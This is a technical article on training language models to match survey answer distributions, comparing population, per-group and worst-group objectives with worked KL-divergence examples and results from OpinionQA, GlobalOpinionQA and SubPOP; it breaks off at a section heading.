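# Worst-group and per-group objectives for matching language models to human opinion

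## Background: survey answers as a training target

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a multiple-choice survey question, it assigns a probability to each answer option. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the shares of people who picked each option in a real survey, and they can also train the model to match those shares. The shares then serve as the training target, as correct answers do in ordinary training.

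Training a model to match survey answers requires choosing whose answers to match. The obvious target is the population marginal, which is the share of the whole population that chooses each answer. A training method can also aim at a separate group distribution for each demographic group, written p_g, which is the share of that group that chooses each answer. A worst-group objective concentrates on whichever group the model fits worst instead of on the average fit. These choices matter mainly when groups disagree, and they become awkward when one group's typical answers include prejudiced ones.

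People match models to opinion data for two different reasons, one of which is survey simulation. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a test of simulated survey responses, tries models as stand-ins because human surveys take money and time to design, field and repeat. Researchers might pre-test a questionnaire on a model before paying for a human sample, or fill a simulated society with artificial respondents (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, *Speak vs. Know*, 2026). They can also change the wording or the respondent profiles and run the survey again (Hou and Wang, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, 2026).

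In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that synthetic surveys built from "digital twins" of respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Synthetic respondents also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. These uneven errors are the practical reason to train on each group's answers and not only on the total.

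The other reason is that many questions have no correct answer, and an assistant's replies to them may shape what its users think. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) start from this worry in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, add that a model which leans towards some populations could promote a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Neither concern implies that a model should match human opinion perfectly. Santurkar and colleagues say that a model should perhaps not match racist views, and they offer their scores as a probe of model behaviour, warning against optimising them indiscriminately. A training objective built on these scores does optimise them, so it has to address that warning.

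### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to respect disagreement, one of which is matching a distribution. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with one made-up question, whether a city should expand car-free streets.

A model with *Overton pluralism* presents every reasonable position in its response: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with *steerable pluralism* can adopt a stated perspective, such as one that prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, and answer faithfully from it. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as the population does. If people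 split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions, the model's answers split the same way.

An Overton response need not convey how many people hold each view. A distributionally matched model conveys the proportions only over many responses to the same question, so a user who asks once may get one view and no hint of the others. Distributional matching therefore suits simulation well, but is more debatable for an assistant.

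These kinds of pluralism also treat prejudice differently. Sorensen and colleagues let the designer of an Overton window add restrictions such as safety, and they accept that a designer may refuse to let users steer a model towards hate speech. Distributional pluralism has no such filter, so the model expresses a harmful opinion in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a window of reasonable answers might mitigate this problem. A harm limit, which caps the probability the model gives to harmful answers, is a numerical version of that suggestion.

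Per-group training is distributional with a steerable element. Wu and Bodhwani write the requirement as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), which means that for question x and group g, the model M should give answer y about as often as the humans H in that group do.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most work in this area draws on two datasets, both assembled from existing surveys. (SubPOP, a collection of subgroup answer shares, serves mainly for training.)

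Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 US adults run by the Pew Research Center. It has 1,498 questions, on topics from guns to automation, and covers 60 demographic groups. One question asks how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much", "not at all" and a refusal. Each underlying record contains one person's choice, their demographic details and a survey weight, which corrects for over- or under-sampling of people like them. To get p_g for Democrats, for example, one rescales the weights of all the Democrats who answered so that they add to one, then sums the weights for each option.

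The 60 groups come from 12 attributes, such as age, religion and income, so every respondent belongs to several groups at once. The population marginal equals the average of the group distributions, weighted by group size, only when the groups divide the population without overlap. The four age bands meet this condition, but groups drawn from different attributes, such as Democrats, widows and Southerners, do not.

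GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives survey answers by country. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project on beliefs and values. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, each record has four fields: the question, the answer options, the source survey, and a list of the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. "A strong economy" drew 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia, while the Anthropic model under test gave it a probability of 1.35%. Because the records hold only national percentages, researchers can't recover the views of groups within a country, such as older Russians, from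 them alone.

Both datasets have the weaknesses of surveys. Santurkar and colleagues mention social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that looks good. This bias matters for any question about prejudice, and GlobalOpinionQA has several, including whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

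Santurkar and colleagues produced the first OpinionQA results in 2023, when they tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Every model was further from overall US opinion than any of the 60 demographic groups was. On most topics the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback had shifted towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents, and one of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. All nine models matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group slightly improved the match for most models but closed none of the gaps.

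### Reading a distribution out of a model

A survey yields a distribution of answers because many people respond to it. A language model is a single system, but researchers can get a distribution from it in three ways.

The oldest method uses **option-token probabilities**. The researcher shows the model the question with lettered options and reads off the probability that the next token (a word or piece of a word) is "A", "B" and so on. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this by giving text-davinci-003 the gun question and describing the respondent as a Democrat. The log-probabilities for A to D are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to add to one gives about 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and practically nothing for the rest. The method needs only one pass through the model. It also suits training, because the probabilities are a smooth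 function of the model's weights and an optimiser can target them directly. Its weakness is that the results can depend on how the question is laid out. Hou and Wang describe work in which many models' distributions moved towards uniform once the researchers randomised the order of the options, although Santurkar and colleagues saw only a small drop in their scores when they shuffled theirs.

With **repeated sampling**, the researcher asks for one answer many times and counts the results. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models reply in free text, as if in an interview, and used a second model to sort the replies into the survey's options, which removes the effect of option letters and their order. Sampling takes many requests when rare answers matter, and the answers can vary surprisingly little. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*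 (2026), which concerns travel destinations and not opinions, 300 separate requests for one destination produced only two distinct answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, reduced the number of requests by having the model write 30 answers in a row in one output. With only 30 draws, even perfect sampling from the human distribution would, on average, assign about 11.5% of the probability to the wrong options.

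The researcher can also ask for **stated percentages**, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This takes only one request, and models tend to state distributions more accurately than they sample from them. But the stated figures need not match the answer the model would give if asked the question directly. Liu and colleagues prompted three models to predict particular groups' opinions on World Values Survey questions, and on 37% of the questions, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the one with the highest option-token probability.

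Scores obtained in different ways are therefore not comparable, and benchmarks differ in how they obtain them. *BehaviorBench* (2026) bases its main distributional scores on repeated answers. *SimBench* (2025) uses token probabilities for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and stated percentages for models further trained to follow instructions. A method that trains the option-token probabilities may leave the stated percentages, or the replies in ordinary conversation, largely unchanged.

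### Measuring the misfit

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare, and it serves for the later calculations too. A yes/no question asks whether the respondent would object to a neighbour of another race. "Yes" is the harmful answer, in the sense that the designer of the training objective has marked it as harmful. Groups A, B and C make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the population, and they say yes at rates of 5%, 15% and 60%. The population marginal for "yes" is then

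0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 14.5%.

These figures are hypothetical. The smallest group is deliberately set furthest from the others because the choice of objective matters most in that case.

A divergence is a number for how far the model's distribution q lies from the human distribution p. It is zero when the two are equal. The *forward KL* divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

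where the sum runs over the answers a. Suppose the model gives "yes" the population's 14.5% and we measure its misfit to group C. The result is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.145) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.855), or about 0.55. Forward KL has a close tie to ordinary training. A model that learns to predict individual respondents' answers minimises the average of −ln q(answer), and that average equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the people.

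*Reverse KL* swaps p and q: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) ). It weights each answer by the model's probability, so it puts little weight on answers to which the model gives little probability. It becomes infinite when the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody chose, which happens easily with a small survey group.

*Total variation*, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, is the share of probability that must move to turn p into q. *Jensen–Shannon* divergence, ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), is the average KL divergence of p and q from their midpoint m = ½(p + q). With natural logarithms it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

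The differences show up when the model's probability of "yes" shrinks while group C stays at 60%:

| Divergence from group C | Model gives "yes" 14.5% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.55 | 2.09 | 4.85 |
| Reverse KL | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Total variation | 0.455 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Forward KL keeps increasing, while the other three level off. The same contrast appears in an example from Wu and Bodhwani, where people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and the model gives 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation is only 0.1, but forward KL is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an answer that one in ten respondents chose.

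Durmus and colleagues report similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon *distance*, which is the square root of the divergence. Published scores therefore depend on the base of the logarithm. For group C and a model at 14.5%, the similarity is 0.66 with natural logarithms and 0.59 with base-two logarithms.

None of these four measures accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose everyone answers the gun question with "a great deal", one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both, even though the first model is closer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They number the options 1 to 4, so the two models' distances are 1 and 3, or 0.33 and 1 after dividing by the largest possible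 distance. They give an answer like "neither good nor bad" the average of the other numbers, and compare refusals separately because refusals have no place on the scale.

Wasserstein distance suits ordered answers, but it assumes that every step on the scale is equally long. It is also easier to score well on than total variation. On 59 economic questions from Pew, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared sampled answers from base models with a guess that gives every option the same probability. The models beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance and in 11 of 21 by total variation. A good score also doesn't prove that a model knows a group's opinions. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched one model's. They found that Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolian answers are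 spread almost evenly over the options.

Any numbering of unordered options, such as religions, would be arbitrary, so total variation, Jensen–Shannon or KL is a better choice for them than Wasserstein distance. The two answers to a yes/no question are one step apart, so Wasserstein distance equals total variation. For groups A, B and C, the important property is whether the measure is bounded, like total variation, or can grow without limit, like forward KL.

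## Matching each group's answers instead of the population's

In the neighbour example, a model that answers "yes" 14.5% of the time matches the population exactly. But its rate is 9.5 percentage points too high for group A, where 5% say yes, and 45.5 points too low for group C, where 60% do. To match both groups, the model would have to answer "yes" at a different rate for each.

### Population misfit and disagreement between groups

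Let w_g be group g's share of the population, so that the population marginal is p̄ = Σ w_g p_g. Let q be a shared output, meaning one answer distribution that the model gives whichever group it serves. The average forward KL over the groups, weighted by size, is

Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖q) = Σ_g w_g Σ_a p_g(a) ln( p_g(a) / q(a) ).

The logarithm splits into ln(p_g/p̄) + ln(p̄/q). The ln(p_g/p̄) part gives the average of KL(p_g‖p̄). In the other part, ln(p̄/q) is the same for every group, so summing w_g p_g(a) over the groups turns it into p̄(a) and leaves KL(p̄‖q). Therefore

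Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖q) = KL(p̄‖q) + Σ_g w_g KL(p_g‖p̄).

*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) calls this the "compensation identity" and notes that it holds very generally, not only for lists of answers. The term KL(p̄‖q) is the population misfit, which training can bring to zero. The other term measures how much the groups disagree. It does not contain q, so no shared output can reduce it. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) proves that this term is zero only when all the distributions are identical.

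For groups A, B and C and a model at 14.5%, the population misfit is zero and the disagreement term is the whole of the average:

| Group | Share of population | "Yes" | KL from the 14.5% output | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| B | 40% | 15% | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 0.548 | 0.055 |
| All | 100% | 14.5% | | 0.078 |

The average misfit across groups, weighted by size, is 0.078 nats, the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms. Group C is a tenth of the population but accounts for 70% of that average. Raising the model's probability of "yes" to 20% would cut C's misfit from 0.55 to 0.38, but it would raise the population misfit from zero to 0.010 and the average to 0.089. A designer who cares most about the worst-served group might accept those increases.

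If the prompt never names a group and the groups are weighted by size, the loss for training on the separate group distributions differs from the loss for training on the population marginal only by a constant, so both have the same optimum and gradients. Per-group targets change the result only when the model can give each group a different answer, or when the groups are weighted some other way.

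Suppose the prompt does name the group, and the model gives an output q_g for that group. If every q_g equals p_g, then the average of the outputs, weighted by group size, equals p̄, so matching every group implies matching the population. This also holds approximately, because KL is convex and so the population misfit of the averaged outputs cannot exceed the average misfit of the groups.

A model can match the population's answers without matching each group's, and its errors can go in opposite directions. One model might answer "yes" at 12% for A, 15% for B and 25% for C, and another at 1%, 12.5% and 90%. Both average exactly 14.5% across the population, so both would pass a check against the population total. But the first nearly erases the differences between the groups, while the second greatly exaggerates how C differs from the others.

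### Training on the population alone

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama-3.2 1B Instruct only on the population marginal. Each example paired an OpinionQA question with the answer shares of all respondents, and the prompts named no group. Training minimized cross-entropy, which amounts to minimizing forward KL from the population marginal.

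On questions held back from training, the mean Wasserstein distance was 0.13, against 0.22 for the untrained model across the dataset. Overconfidence probably caused part of the untrained model's error. Jo also tried temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities without changing how it ranks the options. Using one temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but choosing that temperature requires the human answers to the same question.

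When Jo trained on one of eight topics at a time, such as politics or religion, the model also improved on virtually every other topic. However, accuracy fell on almost all of the 15 topics Jo plotted from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo guesses that training the model to answer opinion questions with letters disturbs its use of answer letters elsewhere. Free-form replies showed no discernible change.

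Even a perfect score in this set-up would not address the disagreement between groups, because nothing in the input indicates whose answers the model should give.

### The per-group objective, step by step

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) include the group in the prompt. They built the SubPOP dataset to train models this way.

1. The prompt states the group as a survey question with its answer filled in, and then asks the target question. For Southerners, it asks which part of the United States the respondent lives in, answers "South", and goes on to ask, for instance, how likely it is that a woman will lose a promotion to a less qualified man.
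2. The model assigns a probability to each option letter. These probabilities are the group-conditioned output q(a | x, g) for question x and group g.
3. The loss for this pair is the forward KL from the group's survey shares, KL(p_g‖q).
4. The optimiser averages the loss over question-group pairs and adjusts a small set of added weights, leaving the original model fixed (a technique called LoRA).

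The objective is therefore

L = average over (x, g) of KL( p_g(· | x) ‖ q(· | x, g) ).

The slope of forward KL with respect to an option's score, the number the model computes before converting scores to probabilities, is q(a) − p_g(a), the model's probability minus the group's share. Each training step therefore raises an option's score in proportion to how far the model's probability falls short of the group's share. If 60% of group C answers "yes" and the model gives that answer a probability of 14.5%, the increase is proportional to 0.6 − 0.145 = 0.455.

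Suh and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B matched groups' opinions better when trained on the share of each group choosing each answer than when trained only on each group's most common answer. Training on the full shares gave an average Wasserstein distance of 0.106 on OpinionQA. Training on only the most common answer gave 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 with no training. Using Wasserstein distance as the loss gave about the same Wasserstein distance as using forward KL, but a worse KL.

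SubPOP has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 question-group pairs. The training set has 3,229 questions from American Trends Panel polls that OpinionQA does not use. The other 133 questions come from the General Social Survey, a separate long-running survey of US adults, and are used to test models on another institution's questions. The 22 groups are based on eight traits: region, education, gender, race or ethnicity, income, party, ideology and religion.

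These groups overlap and leave some people out. Region, for example, includes the Northeast and the South but not the Midwest or the West. The identity above therefore can't apply to all 22 groups at once. Each group also supplies the same number of training examples regardless of its size, so Muslims, who were 0.7% of respondents in one of the polls, count as much in the loss as Protestants, who were 40.8%. This equal weighting need not shift the optimum when outputs are conditioned on the group, because a flexible enough model can drive each group's term to zero separately. It does affect which errors a limited model corrects first.

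### How close the trained models come

Suh and colleagues compare their results with a guess that gives every option the same probability and with a resampling bound. To compute the bound, they redraw respondents at random from a group's own sample and measure how far the new answer shares are from the original ones. That distance is survey noise, and even a model that matched the group's true opinions exactly would probably not get much closer to the survey results.

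| Average Wasserstein distance | OpinionQA, group prompt only | OpinionQA, after training | General Social Survey, group prompt only | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| *Equal-probability guess* | *0.178* | | *0.208* | |
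| *Resampling bound* | *0.031* | | *0.033* | |

Before training, Llama-2-7B scored close to the blind guess even when the prompt named the group. Training closed roughly half of that model's gap to the resampling bound, and about 40% of the gap for Llama-3-70B on OpinionQA, where it started closer to the bound. The models' scores were much more alike after training. More data would help slowly, since a quarter of the training set already gave 72–78% of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral-7B's score to about 0.07.

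The gains were similar across groups. Training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between the prompted Llama-2-7B and the resampling bound for each of the 22 groups, with an average of 46.7%. Suh and colleagues attribute this consistency to the equal number of examples per group, although they did not train a version with unequal numbers to check.

The remaining distances are less even. Muslim and Hindu respondents had the smallest relative gains and the largest remaining distances, at 0.159 and 0.160. Jewish respondents were next at 0.124, and every other group was between 0.091 and 0.118.

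Much of that difference is survey noise. Muslims, Hindus and Jews each made up 2% or less of respondents, and resampling alone produces a distance of 0.089 for Muslims and 0.079 for Hindus, against 0.012 for white respondents. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.070 for Muslims, 0.081 for Hindus and 0.085 for white respondents, which reverses the order. The subtraction is crude because noise and model error do not simply add up. A worst-group rule that used the raw distances would concentrate on Hindus, even though about half of their distance comes from the small number of Hindus in the survey.

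### New groups, new questions and wrong labels

Researchers simulating a survey often need to predict answers for a group or question missing from the training data. Suh and colleagues tested their trained Llama-2-7B on 23 groups beyond the 22 in its training set. The relative gain averaged 43.1%, not far below the 46.7% for the training groups. It was 44.7% for age groups, although no training prompt had mentioned age. The gain was smallest for people whose race fell under "Other" (27.5%) and for Orthodox Christians (29.8%). Suh and colleagues suspect that people in the "Other" group differ too much for the model to infer a common pattern.

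Such gains could come mostly from a better general sense of how Americans answer surveys rather than from the group label. To check, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's output for every other group of the same trait. Among real people, answers differ more as the gap in education widens. The trained model reproduced this pattern even for education levels missing from its training, while the untrained model did not. The label therefore affects the model's output, but the comparison does not measure how much of the gain it explains.

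In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same forward-KL objective on the World Values Survey, with countries as the groups. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on new questions, new countries or both. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a different, randomly chosen country.

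Before training, replacing the country in the prompt with a random one made little difference to most models' scores. After training, it lowered the scores, but the seven models kept between about half and 90% of their gains. Llama3-8B-Instruct's average similarity to the real answers rose from 0.613 to 0.823 with training, and the trained model still scored 0.786 with the wrong country in the prompt. In the terms of the identity, most of the improvement resembles a fall in population misfit, and the rest comes from separating the groups. The analogy is loose, because these are Jensen–Shannon scores and a random country may happen to hold similar views. But Cao and colleagues also found that all the models, trained or not, varied less from country to country than people do.

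The trained Llama3-8B-Instruct generalized better to new countries than to new questions. It scored 0.881 on questions it had trained on for African countries it had not, and 0.777 on new questions for countries it had trained on.

A label may describe a group poorly, and an alternative is to supply some of the group's own answers. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) trains a small separate network to take a group's answer shares on a handful of questions and predict its shares on others. The network is trained on many groups, so it needs no further training for a new one, but someone must first survey that group. In tests on 22 US groups and 14 countries, the method beat the best competing method by an average of 7.1% and 8.4%, respectively.

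### Which way round to take the divergence

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, also train group-conditioned outputs, but they use reverse KL, KL(q‖p_g), as the loss. A model that could match every target exactly would learn the same distributions with either direction of KL. Real models can't, so the direction determines which errors are penalized lightly.

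In group A, 5% say yes. If the model gives "yes" zero probability, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Reverse KL also does little to restore a lost answer. Its slope with respect to an option's score is q(a) [ ln(q(a)/p_g(a)) − KL(q‖p_g) ], which approaches zero as the model's probability q(a) does. If the model gives "yes" 0.01% for group C, where the true share is 60%, forward KL pulls the score up with a slope of 0.60, and reverse KL with a slope of about 0.001. On a question about prejudice, the rare answer is often the prejudiced one, so reverse KL can remove it without anyone having decided to.

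The method of Huang and colleagues first fits the answers of each combination of background traits in a small survey sample. Many combinations contain few people, so their answer shares are noisy. The second stage, which distinguishes the method, therefore compares pairs of combinations that differ in one trait, such as rural and urban. It pools all the pairs with the same difference to estimate how that difference moves answers along the scale. It then applies this shift to the larger combination in each pair to get a steadier target for the smaller one, and updates only the smaller one.

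This makes the strong assumption that moving from the country to the city changes opinions in the same way whatever a person's age or politics. It worked well on five surveys. Huang and colleagues include a baseline that other studies often omit, which reports the small sample's own shares without using a model. That baseline had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the full survey. Fine-tuning in the style of Suh and colleagues gave 0.119 to 0.139, depending on the model, so it hardly improved on its training data. Distribution Shift Alignment gave 0.103 to 0.113. (These distances use a different scale from the SubPOP results.) Huang and colleagues estimate that it reduces the survey data needed for a given accuracy by 53–69%. They score the outputs by Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and neither rises much when a rare answer disappears, so the results don't show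 whether reverse KL made rare answers disappear here.

All of these methods train the choice of an option letter. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to written replies with group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO). The model first produces a token for a "belief", here a survey answer, and then a reply that argues for it. One part of the loss fits the belief token to the group's answer shares. The other part is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one. GDPO fixes the belief before comparing replies. For US opinions with the model Pythia-2.8B, the Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.352 with ordinary DPO and 0.068 with GDPO, and results were similar for Pakistan and South Africa. Each group needs its own model, which Yao and colleagues name as a limitation.

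### What an average distance leaves out

A model can have a fairly low average distance and still show too much or too little disagreement within a group. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the chance that two independent answers coincide, Σ q(a)², and divides the model's value by the human one. A ratio above one means that the model's answers are too uniform, and below one that they are too varied.

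The neighbour example shows that a shared output can be too uniform for one group, C, and too varied for another, A. The model answers "yes" 14.5% of the time, so two of its answers match 75% of the time. Two human answers match 52% of the time in group C and 90.5% in group A, so the ratios of model to human agreement are 1.45 and 0.83.

Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on three surveys, naming the demographic group in the prompt. For each question, they calculated the ratio for every group with at least 60 respondents. Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near one, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 after a little training, then fell back toward one with more. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of one for every model and survey.

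They also prove that the chance of two answers coinciding differs between the model and the humans by at most the square root of the forward KL. Training well enough on the per-group objective must therefore correct the spread eventually. But the bound is loose, since for group C and the 14.5% output it is 0.74, while the actual gap is 0.23. A ratio of one also doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that says "yes" 40% of the time for group C would have exactly the right spread but the wrong majority.

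Another omission is how answers to different questions are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model answer the World Values Survey for ten groups. One used a prompt describing the group, and the other used OpinionGPT, a set of model versions each trained on one group's Reddit posts. OpinionGPT was closer to the real answers on single questions for eight of the ten groups. It often overstated the disagreement within a group, while the prompted model greatly understated it.

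Williams and colleagues then took each group's average answers and worked out which questions' answers rise and fall together across the groups. They compared the resulting pattern with the human one, where a score of one means the same pattern and two random halves of the human data score 0.999. The prompted model scored 0.158 and OpinionGPT scored 0.090, even though OpinionGPT fit single questions better. Neither method trained on survey shares. A model that matched every group's shares exactly would also have the right group averages and would pass this test. But the per-group objective doesn't constrain how answers combine within one person, for instance whether the people in group C who object to the neighbour also distrust the courts, because each question-group pair enters the loss separately. Simulating coherent individuals therefore requires more than this objective.

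The average fit can also improve while the fit for particular groups gets worse. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, corrected the models' outputs without changing the models themselves. Using data from all groups together, they fitted a regression that maps the model's probability for an answer to the share of people who chose it, then rescaled the results to add to one. This improved the fit in 94.8% of their combinations of dataset, model and method of asking.

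The comparison of world regions used prompts that named no region, so every region received the same corrected answers. The average match over five models rose from 82.3 to 87.5 out of 100. Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1 and Western Africa from 80.6 to 89.4, while Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6 and Northern Europe from 86.2 to 84.1. With only four to six test examples per group, few of the individual changes are statistically significant, but their direction is what we would expect from the identity. The original answers were close to those of the rich English-speaking and Nordic countries, so moving the shared answers towards the middle brought them closer to most regions' answers and further from those countries' answers.

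## When one set of answers must serve every group

An assistant usually does not know the religion, region or politics of the person asking it a question, so it has to give everyone a shared output. The designer can then only decide how to spread the misfit. Minimising the average, weighted by group size, leads to the population marginal, which serves group C badly in the neighbour example. A worst-group objective instead chooses the output q that minimises

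max_g KL(p_g‖q),

the largest divergence among the groups.

### Finding the optimum for a yes/no question

Total variation is the simplest case because a group's misfit is the gap between its rate and the model's. Groups A and C have the lowest and highest rates, 5% and 60%, so the best shared output is their midpoint, 32.5%, which is 27.5 points from each. Group B's rate lies between theirs, so it doesn't affect the result.

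With forward KL the extremes again decide the matter. For a fixed q, KL(p‖q) is a convex function of p, so it is largest at one end of the range of groups. Raising q from 5% towards 60% increases A's divergence and reduces C's, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Let H(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p) be the entropy of a group's answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Setting the two divergences equal and rearranging gives

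ln( q/(1−q) ) = ( H(p_A) − H(p_C) ) / ( p_C − p_A ) = (0.1985 − 0.6730) / 0.55 = −0.863,

so q is about 29.7%, and both groups are 0.197 nats away from it. This optimum is below the midpoint because A's answers are more predictable than C's, and forward KL penalises a given error more heavily for a predictable group.

| Misfit | Model says "yes" 14.5% (population marginal) | 29.7% (forward-KL optimum) | 32.5% (total-variation optimum) |
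|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, forward KL | 0.047 | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| Group B, forward KL | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.080 |
| Group C, forward KL | 0.548 | 0.197 | 0.159 |
| Average weighted by size, forward KL | 0.078 | 0.142 | 0.163 |
| Largest total variation, in points | 45.5 | 30.3 | 27.5 |

Moving from the population marginal to the forward-KL optimum cuts C's misfit by almost two thirds, while the average misfit nearly doubles.

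### The redundancy-capacity theorem

The general result comes from data compression. A code designed for data with distribution q wastes an average of KL(p‖q) nats per symbol, called redundancy, when the data follow p. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú, 2017) describes the worst case as a zero-sum game in which a designer chooses the code and an opponent chooses the source that the code handles worst. For a language model, the designer chooses the answer probabilities and the opponent chooses the group.

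Let λ be a set of group weights, and let m_λ = Σ λ_g p_g be the mixture of group distributions that they produce. The redundancy-capacity theorem states that

min_q max_g KL(p_g‖q) = max_λ Σ_g λ_g KL(p_g‖m_λ).

The best q is the mixture m_λ whose weights maximise the right-hand side. Every group with positive weight is equally far from this mixture, and no group is further away. In the example, the weights are about 55% on A, 45% on C and none on B, so the mixture is 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 60%, which is again about 29.7%.

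The right-hand side is the "capacity" in the theorem's name. It measures how much one person's answer reveals about their group when the opponent decides how often to draw from each group. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) interprets the common distance as the radius of the set of distributions and the best q as its centre, which is why the quantity is also called the information radius. *The Rényi Capacity and Center* (Nakiboğlu, 2016) reports that Kemperman proved the general version of the theorem and credited the finite case, which covers surveys, to Claude Shannon.

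The proof has four steps.

1. The largest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average, because an average can put all its weight on the largest number. The designer is therefore minimising max_λ Σ λ_g KL(p_g‖q).
2. This sum is linear in λ and convex in q. Sion's minimax theorem then allows the minimum and maximum to change places, so the opponent can choose λ before the designer chooses q without changing the result. Sion's theorem needs finite values and KL can be infinite, so van Erven and Harremoës mix a little of the uniform distribution into q and then let that share shrink to nothing.
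3. Once λ is fixed, the best q is m_λ, by the same decomposition that makes the population marginal best for the average.
4. The opponent now picks the λ that maximises the disagreement. At the optimum, the weighted average of the divergences equals the largest one, which is possible only if every group with positive weight attains the largest.

A maximum is at least as large as any average, so any choice of group weights gives a lower bound on the worst-group misfit. *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) uses this bound with equal weights. Equal weights on A and C give a bound of 0.195 nats, just under the true value of 0.197, while the population's own weights give only 0.078. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the optimum never exceeds ln n for a question with n answers, because giving every answer the same probability already keeps each group's misfit at or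 below ln n.

Nakiboğlu also proves that the worst-group misfit of any output q is at least the radius plus KL(centre‖q). To come within 0.01 nats of the lowest possible worst-group misfit, a model must therefore answer "yes" between roughly 24% and 36% of the time, so a designer can't keep it near 14.5%.

### How the choice of divergence changes the centre

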